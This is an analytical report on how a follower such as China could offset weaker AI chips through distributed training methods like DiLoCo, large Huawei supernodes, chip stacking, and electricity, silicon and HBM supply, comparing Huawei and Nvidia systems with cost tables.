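Companies have already linked separate sites on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. A follower that needs more power because its chips are less efficient could spread its demand over several power grids in the same way. Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer single large sites while they can get enough power for them, because a network of sites adds faults, permits and engineering work.

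#### How DiLoCo works

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, makes the exchange less frequent. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced it for groups of chips with poor connections between them. One round works as follows:

1. Every site starts from the same parameters, θ<sub>old</sub>, and has its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for *H* steps with an ordinary optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Site *m* ends up with its own version, θ<sub>m</sub>.
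3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved, and the sites average these differences:

   Δ = average of (θ<sub>old</sub> − θ<sub>m</sub>)

4. A second, "outer" optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ<sub>old</sub>. It has momentum, meaning that it carries over part of the direction of earlier rounds.
5. Every site receives the new parameters, and the next round begins.

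If the outer optimiser simply subtracted Δ, the result would be the average of the sites' models. Adding momentum gives a much better model.

Exchanging data less often saves a lot of time. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, so a site must send 0.8 terabytes of 16-bit numbers at each exchange. This takes about a minute over a link of 100 gigabits per second. If a training step takes five seconds and the sites exchange after every step, they spend more than nine-tenths of their time waiting. If they exchange after every 500 steps, they wait less than 3% of the time.

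#### What it costs in quality

Models trained separately at different sites diverge, and averaging them can lose some of what each has learned. Douillard and colleagues found no such loss with eight groups of chips and 500 times less communication. But Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) concluded from later measurements that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend gives a factor of six for 10,000 sites but a loss of only about 14% for two, so a follower with a few large data centres would lose far less than a network of volunteers.

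The loss may also shrink as models grow. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites results in which DiLoCo outperformed ordinary data parallelism in some settings. Nobody has published a comparison at the size of the leader's largest runs.

#### Successors and mixed sites

DiLoCo exchanges data less often, but each exchange still sends the whole model at once. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. It also uses only 4 bits for each number it sends.

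Both versions still make every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, removes that requirement. Each site sends fragments to a central program, which combines whatever arrives within a short waiting period and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that breaks down can rejoin later.

Google tested this with eight groups of chips, training models of up to 9 billion parameters. The models scored about as well as models from ordinary training, but such scores may be too coarse to reveal a loss equal to a third of the compute. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for data parallelism that could continue with fewer chips when some failed. The system could help a follower whose many weak chips fail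 often, although the failures were simulated and the real system had only thousands of chips.

The same work includes a test with two generations of Google's TPUs. The slowest group was 18% behind the fastest before Google added further random delays. When the groups waited for each other, they did useful work 84% of the time. Without waiting, they reached 100%, and the model's average score on text was slightly higher. But an 18% difference is much smaller than the threefold gap a follower may face, and the model had only 2 billion parameters.

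#### How far it has gone

The largest Decoupled DiLoCo run across distant sites seems to have trained a 12-billion-parameter model in four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, describes the run.

Small companies have trained models over the ordinary internet. Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 6 × 10²² FLOP. Participants trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes exchanging results. Nous Research's Consilience has 40 billion parameters, and at the end of 2025 Covenant AI was training a model with 72 billion. Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed runs of this kind used about a thousandth of the compute used for the leading models of the time.

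Epoch AI thinks finding enough chips will be a bigger obstacle than slow connections. For a run like INTELLECT-1, it estimates that sending fewer numbers, with fewer bits in each, would allow 64 times as much compute, and that overlapping communication with training would allow another fourfold increase. Together, these changes would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the scale of GPT-4's. The compute used in internet-based runs has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, but the networks are so small that Epoch AI does not expect them to catch up this decade.

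That forecast is about volunteers and small companies. A country or large company that owns many data centres can avoid most of the loss by building fast links between them and using few sites, but it still needs enough chips to fill those sites.

#### Did China do it first?

In September 2024 the industry analyst Patrick Moorhead wrote on X that China had been the first to train a single generative AI model across several data centres. Windows Central's *China is "the first to train a single generative AI model"* repeated the claim and suggested that the developer had combined different brands of chips. Moorhead heard the claim from an unnamed "very large company" in a conversation covered by a confidentiality agreement. The article doesn't identify the model, developer or site, and it gives no measurements. Such training was technically plausible by then, since DiLoCo had appeared ten months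 earlier, but the claim is hearsay and gives no indication of the model's size or quality.

### Many separate runs

Ten small training runs can't replace one large one. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, ten times the compute trains a model about 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much text. Ten separate runs produce ten small models, each of which has to learn the same basics. Averaging their parameters at the end doesn't help, because models that start from different random numbers store what they learn in different places. DiLoCo avoids this problem by giving every site the same parameters after each round.

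If Epoch AI's trend holds, ten sites joined by DiLoCo would achieve about as much as a single site with 6.4 times the compute of one of them. If the sites trained separate models without any exchange, even the best of the ten would be trained with only one site's compute.

Other work is easy to split up because its parts don't need each other's intermediate results. Researchers can test different training methods on separate clusters, though results from small experiments don't always hold in large runs. Copies of a finished model can answer different users' questions or generate synthetic data to train other models. Each copy needs only enough chips to hold the model, and the copies can run at sites far apart.

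#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning after its main training, can be partly split up. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training then makes the better attempts more likely. Because the attempts are independent, scattered chips can generate them and send back only text. These chips need the model's updated parameters from time to time, but many systems let them use a version two to five training steps old, so they can keep generating attempts while the new one arrives.

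Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 scattered machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, the machines that generated attempts at problems used four times as much compute as those that trained the model, so about four-fifths of the compute went to work that was easy to spread out. But training the original model still takes one large run.

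Writing attempts depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the parameters it uses from memory. For a single attempt,

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the parameters

A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A chip generating one sequence at a time must read the whole model from memory for each token. Huawei's 910C, with a memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes a second, can therefore generate at most 50 tokens a second, and Nvidia's B200, with 8 terabytes a second, at most 125.

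A chip can write many attempts at once because it can use each reading of the parameters for all of them. By its peak figures, the 910C would need about 235 simultaneous attempts before arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, became the limit. But each attempt also needs its own record of the text so far, which takes up memory and has to be reread for every token. When attempts are long, fewer fit in memory at once and bandwidth remains the bottleneck.

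Writing attempts suits the 910C slightly better than training does, because it takes 2.5 of them to match a B200's memory bandwidth and three to match its arithmetic. Chips with much older memory do worse. At 50 tokens a second, a 20,000-token attempt takes just under seven minutes. With a tenth of the bandwidth, it takes more than an hour, and adding chips to write other attempts doesn't speed it up. By the time it finishes, the model may be more than a few training steps ahead, so the developer must either slow the training down or discard the attempt.

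## How much can packaging and larger systems make up for older manufacturing?

A follower that cannot shrink its transistors can still use more of them together, by packing several pieces of silicon into one unit and by linking hundreds or thousands of units into a supernode. Catching up here means matching one of the leader's systems, such as a rack of 72 chips, rather than a single chip. Huawei has already built a system that beats the competing Nvidia rack, but it needs more than five times as many chips and four times the power.

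### What packaging can and cannot restore

Nvidia's B200 and Huawei's 910C each put two dies side by side in one package to get around the limit on die size. The same method puts high-bandwidth memory millimetres from the processor, so thousands of short wires can carry data between them at once.

Stacking dies on top of each other brings circuits closer still. The older method joins them with tiny balls of solder. In hybrid bonding, chipmakers polish both surfaces flat and fuse their copper contacts directly, so the contacts can be much smaller. B.W. Yang of National Tsing Hua University, quoted in TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, says this raises the number of connections on a four-square-centimetre chip from about 12,000 to over a million.

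Shorter links save energy only on moving data. Suppose a chip reads one number from separate memory chips for every hundred multiplications. By Dally's 45 nm figures, a multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules and such a read takes 640, so the total is 10.1 picojoules per multiplication. If stacking cut the energy of each read to a tenth, the total would fall to 4.3. Even if reads took no energy, the 3.7 picojoules of arithmetic would remain, which only better transistors, a lower voltage or shorter numbers can reduce.

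Packaging also doesn't get more transistors out of a wafer. Two 7 nm dies use the same wafer area whether or not they share a package, so a follower that doubles the silicon in each unit gets half as many units from its factories.

### CloudMatrix 384 against Nvidia's NVL72

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of its 910C chips. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares it with the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips. It puts CloudMatrix's speed on 16-bit numbers at 300 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion FLOP/s). TechRadar's *No Nvidia?* gives 180 petaFLOP/s for the NVL72. The last column of the table adjusts SemiAnalysis's ratios to compare CloudMatrix with enough NVL72 racks to reach the same 300 petaFLOP/s.

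| | CloudMatrix relative to one NVL72 | Relative to NVL72s with equal FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5.3× | 3.2× |
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 1.7× | 1× |
| Memory capacity | 3.6× | 2.2× |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| Power | 4.1× | 2.5× |

Per unit of arithmetic speed, Huawei's system has about a quarter more memory bandwidth and more than twice the memory, which makes it easier to keep its chips computing.

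By this comparison, CloudMatrix uses 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's system for the same computing, or 2.3 times as much according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Since both companies' chips contain two dies, it also needs 3.2 times as many dies. Patel and colleagues add that TSMC had made the dies in the vast majority of 910Cs, and that the memory also came from abroad. CloudMatrix is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese factories can supply, though it does show well what 7 nm chips can do in a large system.

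#### How the links work

Nvidia connects the chips in an NVL72 with copper cables. At these speeds a signal fades within a metre or two of copper, which is one reason all 72 chips sit in one rack. Huawei's system needs too many chips to fit in one rack. It fills 16 racks, 12 for processors and four for switches, so it uses optical links.

An optical link has a transceiver at each end. One converts the electrical signal into flashes of laser light, which travel through a glass fibre, and the other converts them back. Light fades very little over the length of a data centre, but each conversion uses power and each transceiver can fail. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 transceivers in one CloudMatrix, or 18 per chip. Huawei chose a simpler type without the processor that normally cleans up the signal, which saves power but leaves more of the correction to the chips at either end.

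Nvidia announced a similar system in 2022, with 256 H100s joined by optical links, but decided against producing it because the transceivers and the extra layer of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Nvidia had faster chips, so it could do without such a system. Patel and colleagues nevertheless think Huawei's way of linking chips is arguably a generation ahead of what Nvidia and AMD were selling in 2025.

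*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Huawei's own account of the system, describes 48 servers with eight 910Cs each. Every server contains seven switch chips, each with 16 links to 16 different switches in the central racks. Each central switch has 48 ports, one for each server. The links out of a server can carry as much data as the links inside it, so all the servers can send at full speed without overloading the central switches.

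Zuo and colleagues report that in CloudMatrix, sending data between servers instead of within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay. The added delay is small compared with the 9 microseconds that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allowed for starting a piece of work and passing on the result. Developers can therefore spread tensor parallelism over many CloudMatrix servers instead of keeping it within one.

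However, the fast network only connects chips within a supernode. A cluster of 300,000 chips would contain about 780 CloudMatrix systems, and a more conventional network would have to carry data between them. Larger supernodes reduce the traffic on that network but do not eliminate it.

Zuo and colleagues tested the system by running a finished model, DeepSeek-R1, rather than training one. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, and the large network let them spread its experts over 320 dies, one to a die. Each 910C generated 1,943 tokens a second. DeepSeek's own service averaged 1,850 on each of its H800s, so for this job the 910C seems to be about as good as a Hopper chip. The comparison is loose, because DeepSeek's figure comes from daily operation and Huawei's from a test. When Huawei required a new token for each user within 15 milliseconds instead of 50, each chip's output fell to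 538 tokens a second.

The paper also claims better efficiency than Nvidia's chips, but it measures efficiency as tokens per unit of peak arithmetic speed, which doesn't account for power use. When memory bandwidth limits output, a chip with less arithmetic speed can score higher on this measure without producing more text.

### The Atlas 950 and 960

CloudMatrix is the only one of Huawei's large AI systems with a long record of use. In September 2026, Huawei announced that it had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes with 910C chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Huawei Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips* (2026) attributes those deployments to CloudMatrix's successor, the Atlas 950. TechNode's version is more likely, because Huawei did not plan to start the Atlas 950's commercial rollout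 until the last quarter of 2026, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*.

On paper, the Atlas 950 links up to 8,192 of the newer Ascend 950 chips in 160 cabinets and performs 8 exaFLOP/s (8,000 petaFLOP/s) on 8-bit numbers, according to TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026). That is about 980 trillion FLOP/s per chip. The figures in Zuo and colleagues' paper imply that the 910C performs about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, though on whole numbers rather than floating-point numbers. If the two are comparable, the newer chip is about a third slower at 8-bit arithmetic, and the Atlas 950's whole gain over the 910C system comes from using 21 times as many chips.

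Nvidia's Blackwell chips do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. At the 8-bit rate, 22 NVL72 racks, which hold about 1,600 chips, would match a full Atlas 950. Huawei would need five of its chips for each of Nvidia's, up from a little over three with the 910C. The Atlas 950's strength is its network, which provides 16.3 petabytes a second of bandwidth, or about 2 terabytes a second for each chip.

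Customers may be getting a much smaller system. The Atlas 950 that Huawei presented in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, according to Jin's *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (2026). Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026) repeats the company's claim that the system has entered "large-scale commercial use". Huawei also planned to rent out Ascend 950 clusters over the internet, from 30 September in China and from 30 November elsewhere, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

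According to Jin's headline, the 1,024-chip system is several times as fast as the NVL144, an Nvidia system from the Rubin generation that follows Blackwell. That compares single systems, and a customer can buy several NVL144s. Computing per watt and per die would be a fairer comparison, and CloudMatrix did worse than Blackwell on both. Nvidia has also released the GB300, which is better than the GB200, since SemiAnalysis made its comparison.

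Huawei unveiled the Atlas 960 in September 2026, but the system is not yet available. Huawei expects to release the training version of its Ascend 960 chip in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the version for running models in the third quarter of 2027. It promises about twice the computing performance of the previous chips. The Atlas 960 is also Huawei's first supernode with near-packaged optics, which convert electrical signals to light right beside the processor instead of at the edge of the circuit board. This saves energy because the electrical signals travel a much shorter distance.

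NDTV Profit reports that Huawei's Atlas 960 will connect up to 4,000 processors and train models with 10 trillion parameters 2.3 times as fast as the Atlas 950. If each new chip is twice as fast as an old one, 4,000 of them have about the same total arithmetic speed as the 8,192 chips in a full Atlas 950. In that case, either the claimed gain comes from better use of the chips, or Huawei is comparing the new system with a smaller Atlas 950.

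### Tau Scaling and LogicFolding

He Tingbo's proposal for chips themselves is the Tau Scaling Law, which she presented in May 2026. Tau, the Greek letter τ, stands for the delay of a signal in a wire, which depends on the wire's resistance and capacitance:

τ = resistance × capacitance

A wire's resistance and capacitance both grow with its length, so halving the length cuts the signal delay to a quarter. Designers can reduce the delay in long wires by adding amplifiers along them, but those take up space and use energy. One proposal is for engineers to shorten delays everywhere, from the transistor to the data centre, instead of concentrating on smaller transistors.

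Tau Scaling is a goal, unlike Moore's law, which describes a rate of progress. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *HUAWEI presents the Tau (τ) Scaling Law*, Huawei says it has mass-produced 381 chips on this principle over the past six years, so most of the engineering behind it must predate the name. Critics cited in Inside Retail also note that chip designers have always tried to reduce delays.

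LogicFolding, the newer part, splits a circuit into two layers and bonds one on top of the other, so that a signal can take a short vertical path instead of crossing the chip. Splitting a square block into two equal layers makes each side 29% shorter. Wires that ran from edge to edge shrink by the same proportion, which halves their delay.

Huawei's first phone chip with this design, the Kirin 9050 Pro, has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in its predecessor, according to Global Times' *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). Huawei aims to reach the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

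#### What the density figure counts

TechSoda reports an objection from SemiAnalysis that makes this target much less impressive. Huawei counts the transistors in both layers but divides by the area of only one. If the layers are the same size, 238 million works out to 119 million per layer, compared with 155 million in the same area of the old flat chip. Each transistor therefore takes up about 30% more silicon than before. The new chip fits more transistors into a given footprint, which is useful in a phone, but an AI developer short of wafers would be worse off.

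Huawei's way of counting also gives the leader, TSMC, a much higher density. Counted this way, AMD's MI450X, an AI chip that stacks a 2 nm layer on a 3 nm one, has a theoretical density of 460 million transistors per square millimetre, while Huawei's target for 2031 is 295 million. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei that LogicFolding was a breakthrough for Huawei but no threat to TSMC, which had been stacking dies for almost ten years. Nvidia depends on TSMC, but his point is sound, because stacking multiplies the density a company already has and TSMC's transistors are smaller.

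Liao Heng says Huawei goes further than ordinary stacking by dividing the most time-critical paths of a circuit between layers. AMD has mostly put extra memory or input/output circuits on a separate layer. Splitting the logic itself is much harder, so Huawei may have a lead in this skill, although nothing prevents TSMC's customers from learning it.

#### What the first chips showed

Liao said in July, according to China Daily, that the world would learn how far Huawei had narrowed the gap once research firms took the new chip apart. The Kirin 9050 Pro appeared in the folding Mate XT 2 on 7 September and in the Mate 90 Pro Max on 1 October. The cheaper Mate 90 and Mate 90 Pro use other chips (Chu, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*).

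A teardown by the video channel Geekerwan confirmed that Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro has two stacked dies with their copper contacts fused together (Bùi, *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, 3 October). The upper die appears to come from SMIC's newest 7 nm-class process, N+3, and the lower one from the older N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. About 80,000 vertical connections carry power and signals up through the lower die, and the space around them takes up 8% of its usable area.

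The teardown supports part of Liao's claim, since every major block of the chip spans both dies. But in the fastest processor core, most of the calculating circuits are on the upper die, and the fast memory that feeds them is directly below. This is closer to AMD's stacked memory than to a circuit split between two dies, though Bùi notes that Huawei's connections are much denser.

Huawei reports that the main processor cores use 41% less power than their predecessors for the same performance. Much of this saving comes from a lower voltage. Signals take less time to travel shorter paths, so designers can let the transistors switch more slowly, at 0.9 volts instead of 1.1. Energy rises with the square of the voltage, so this alone saves about 33%. Packaging can thus indirectly reduce the energy of an operation without better transistors.

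Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, examined Huawei's previous chip, the Kirin 9030 Pro, for SemiAnalysis. They found that SMIC had matched the density of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process, without EUV. But Huawei's fastest core drew 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core was 20% faster at 1 watt. A 41% saving would bring Huawei's core down to about 2.7 watts, still well above Apple's. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap to Huawei's core designs as well as the older process, so a better design could close some of the remaining gap.

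#### Heat, yield and design software

Analysts at Bernstein warned that stacking puts more power into the same area and could overheat the chip. TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026) describes He's reply, a paper from September with Huawei's own measurements. She argues that moving data accounts for much of a chip's energy use, so shorter paths produce less heat. If the phone chip uses 59% of the power on 62.5% of the area, as Huawei's figures suggest, each square millimetre gives off about 6% less heat than before. Raising the clock speed would use up that margin. An AI chip is also harder to cool, because it draws hundreds of watts for weeks and the heat from one layer has to pass through the other.

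Yield may be the bigger obstacle. TechSoda reports that Huawei bonds whole wafers together, partly because export controls restrict the machines that place individual dies on a wafer. A manufacturer that bonds whole wafers cannot discard the faulty dies first. If 70% of the dies on each wafer work and faults occur at random, only 49% of two-layer stacks and 34% of three-layer stacks work, before any losses from the bonding itself. Designers can rescue some stacks by switching off faulty sections, which is easier on AI chips because they consist of many identical units. Huawei has not published its yields or costs.

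LogicFolding also needs software that can plan a circuit in three dimensions, and the American companies Cadence and Synopsys dominate chip design software. Cao (2026) reports in *Can Huawei's breakthrough help China's chip design software firms catch US rivals?* that researchers at Peking University presented a prototype one day after He's announcement, and that the Chinese company Empyrean followed with a tool for checking stacked designs. Analysts told Cao that breaking the American companies' dominance would still be difficult.

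The most important limit for AI is timing, because Huawei plans to bring LogicFolding to its AI chips only around 2030, with the Ascend 990, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*. Until then, Tau Scaling can help AI developers mainly through faster links between chips. Huawei also projects that "hardware integration" will grow more than a hundredfold by 2035, but integration does not measure computing speed.

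### Stacked memory on 14 nm logic

Wei Shaojun, vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, has proposed using an even older process, with hybrid bonding to join 14 nm processors to 18 nm DRAM, the ordinary type of working memory (TrendForce, 2025). He argued that such a chip could approach the performance of Nvidia's 4 nm processors and that Chinese companies could supply everything it needs. The reasoning is that chips waste much of their time and energy fetching data, so placing memory directly against the processor could make up for slow transistors.

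Wei gave a speed of 120 trillion FLOP/s at about 60 watts, or 2 trillion FLOP/s per watt, but did not specify the numerical precision. TweakTown's *China says its homegrown 14nm chips rival NVIDIA's 4nm chips* treated the proposal as a finished product. 3DTested called it strictly hypothetical and found no evidence that anyone in China could build it with the technology available there.

If Wei meant 16-bit numbers, his chip would come close to the efficiency of the B200, which performs 2.25 trillion FLOP/s per watt. If he meant 8-bit numbers, it would be less than half as efficient. In either case it would be far slower. At 16 bits, matching one B200 would take 19 of Wei's chips. According to Geopolitechs, he also spoke of building a supercomputer with 10²¹ FLOP/s. That would take 8.3 million of his chips, compared with about 440,000 B200s, and linking them would be much harder than linking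 the chips in Huawei's CloudMatrix.

The design makes more sense for running models than for training them, because a 14 nm processor with very fast memory may be good enough for generating text. Memory capacity would be a problem, because a few layers of bonded DRAM hold much less than the tall stacks of HBM around a B200. DRAM also loses its contents faster when it is hot, which limits how much power the processor beneath it can use.

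## Can a follower get enough chips and electricity?

A follower that uses more chips to make up for weaker ones needs both the chips and the electricity to run them. Catching up here means matching total compute, first for one cluster and then for a whole country. In an example RAND gave in May 2025, 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs do the work of 100,000 Nvidia B200s. At that size the extra electricity is cheap, and China has plenty of it. Chips are much scarcer, mainly because they need high-bandwidth memory, which China can hardly make yet.

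### What the extra electricity costs

A B200 draws up to 1,000 watts and a 910C up to 700, according to Blablová and Rahman. Their figures for performance per dollar imply prices of about $35,000 and $26,000. The 910C may cost less, since Reuters' sources put its 2026 price at just over 110,000 yuan, or about $16,400, according to Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio* (2026). The table uses both prices and assumes the chips run at full power all year, with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

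| | 100,000 B200s | 300,000 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed | 225 exaFLOP/s | 226 exaFLOP/s |
| Chip power | 100 MW | 210 MW |
| Electricity per year | 0.88 TWh | 1.84 TWh |
| Cost of electricity per year | $88 million | $184 million |
| Price of the chips | $3.5 billion | $4.9–7.8 billion |
| High-bandwidth memory | 19 million GB | 38 million GB |

The follower pays $96 million a year more for electricity, which is less than 3% of the price of the leader's chips. Over five years the extra cost is about $480 million, or 14% of that price. Cooling, servers and network links add to both bills, and for whole systems the power ratio is closer to 2.5 than to 2.1. But even twice the extra cost would be small compared with the price of the chips.

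If the follower's cluster reaches 30% utilisation and the leader's reaches 40%, the follower needs 400,000 chips instead of 300,000. The extra 100,000 cost $1.6 billion to $2.6 billion to buy and $61 million a year to power.

Jensen Huang's claim that a country with free electricity need not care how much work a chip does per watt therefore holds up well. But free electricity doesn't help the follower much, because electricity isn't the main expense. If the follower paid nothing for electricity and the leader paid 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the follower would save $88 million a year. At that rate, it would take 16 to 48 years to recover the higher price of its chips.

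### Khan and Mann's model of older nodes

Electricity looked far more important in 2020, when Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University published *AI Chips*. They compared the cost of making and running a chip with the same number of transistors at different nodes. For the production cost, they estimated what TSMC would charge to make the chip at each node and added the costs of design, packaging and testing. They then calculated the chip's yearly electricity cost. The last column below adds three years of electricity to the production cost.

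| Node | Production cost | Electricity per year | Total after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | $3,877 | $9,667 | $32,878 |
| 28 nm | $740 | $2,320 | $7,700 |
| 16/12 nm | $577 | $622 | $2,443 |
| 10 nm | $487 | $404 | $1,699 |
| 7 nm | $421 | $242 | $1,147 |
| 5 nm | $426 | $194 | $1,008 |

On these figures, a follower with 90 nm chips cannot catch up, because it pays 33 times as much as one with 5 nm chips. At 28 nm it still pays almost eight times as much. But a follower with 7 nm chips pays only 14% more over three years, and China can make 7 nm chips. The model is therefore a much stronger argument against using very old chips than against using chips one node behind, where it is weak.

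Chips have since become more expensive relative to the electricity they use. In the model, a 5 nm chip runs for just over two years before its electricity has cost as much as making it. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a B200 would have to run for 40 years before its electricity had cost as much as its purchase price. Part of the difference is Nvidia's profit, which the model leaves out, but even if a B200 cost only a fifth of its price to make, it would take eight years. The model also leaves out high-bandwidth memory, which has become a large part of the cost of an AI chip. And it assumes everyone can buy from TSMC, whereas a Chinese designer has to use a Chinese factory that wastes more of its wafers.

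### Power for a whole country

China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, compared with roughly 4,400 in the United States. It also added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity that year, while the United States added about 50. Much of China's new capacity was wind and solar, which on average produce well below their rated capacity, but the difference is still very large. RAND's 300,000 910Cs would use less than 0.02% of China's electricity.

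Matching all of Nvidia's production would be harder. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that two million Huawei chips in 2026 would provide 4% of the computing power Nvidia produces that year. Matching all of it would therefore take 50 million Huawei chips. At 700 watts each, they would draw 35 gigawatts, about 3% of China's electricity. If one Nvidia B200 has the computing power of three Huawei chips, the United States would need about 17 million B200s for the same computing, which would also use about 3% of its electricity. China's larger electricity supply roughly offsets the lower efficiency of its chips.

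National totals are a poor guide to how quickly a developer can connect a new data centre to the grid, which is often what American developers are waiting for. Huang may also be right that China has data centres with power but no chips, which would give it a head start once the chips arrived.

### Enough silicon

Processor dies are not currently the tightest limit. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below, by what it calls a conservative estimate, at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The estimate doesn't separate 7 nm from SMIC's newest process, N+3, which some people class as 5 nm. This matters little for the number of transistors, because Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3 only matches the density of TSMC's improved 7 nm process.

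Only some of those wafers become AI chips. SemiAnalysis's baseline forecast is that Huawei's Ascend series, which includes the 910C, will use at most 20,000 wafers a month. If SMIC devoted all its advanced capacity to Ascend, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. Huawei is also building its own factories, only some of which are under export controls.

Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half of SMIC's 7 nm chips work, compared with 90% of TSMC's, so SMIC needs almost twice as many wafers for the same output. At 30 working dies per wafer, which fits SemiAnalysis' estimate, RAND's 300,000 910Cs, with two dies each, would take 20,000 wafers, or about ten days of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026. The 50 million chips needed to match Nvidia would take about 280,000 wafers a month, nearly five times that capacity. SMIC can therefore make enough dies for a very large cluster, but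 not enough to match Nvidia's output.

### Not enough memory

Chips for training AI also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and its leading makers are SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The United States has barred sales of HBM to China since December 2024. No Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026).

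The most advanced Chinese effort to make HBM is at CXMT, the country's largest maker of DRAM, which manufacturers stack to make HBM. CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E, a recent generation, to several Chinese chip designers and plans limited production by the end of 2026. Only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E works, compared with about 70% at SK hynix, and in tests CXMT's version performed more like the older HBM3. CXMT has enough factories and money but has difficulty making this particular product. It has three plants that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and it made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

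Using more of the weaker chips worsens the follower's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the part it has most trouble getting. A 910C has 128 gigabytes of HBM and a B200 has 192, so replacing one B200 with three 910Cs takes twice as much HBM, though it can be an older and slower kind.

The American plans for the ban leaked in July 2024, five months before the restrictions, and RAND reported in 2025 that Chinese companies had used the time to stockpile enough HBM for several years. That estimate now looks too optimistic. By 2026, according to Reuters' sources in Ámbito, Chinese chipmakers were increasingly relying on the grey market, where HBM often costs several times what buyers outside China pay. Huawei raised the price of the 910C by more than a fifth and that of the 950PR, a newer chip for running models, from 60,000 yuan to over 80,000. For the 950DT, which is also meant for training,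 it was asking more than 250,000 yuan before the chip went on sale.

At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei admitted that its production could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Huawei designs its own high-bandwidth memory but has not disclosed who makes it.

Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the binding limit on Huawei's production. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, counting stockpiled and smuggled HBM as well as slower substitutes. With Chinese-made HBM alone, the figure could stay around 1% through 2028. So most of Huawei's current output may depend on memory that China cannot yet replace.

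### Huawei's output, counted in B200s

Estimates of Huawei's production differ by a factor of three or four for the same year, partly because they start from different evidence.

The lowest estimate for 2025 comes from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, who told Congress that China could make just 200,000 advanced chips that year. The Wire China contrasts his figure with a report that put production of the 910C alone at 50,000 a month, or 600,000 a year. Blablová and Rahman give a reported target of 400,000 for the 910B and 910C together. The Council on Foreign Relations used very aggressive assumptions of 800,000 chips in 2025 and two million in 2026 to show that even those would leave Huawei far behind.

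DIGITIMES (2026), a Taiwanese research firm, forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end AI chips in 2026, and that Huawei will have more than half of the domestic market. This suggests that Huawei will ship at least a million of them.

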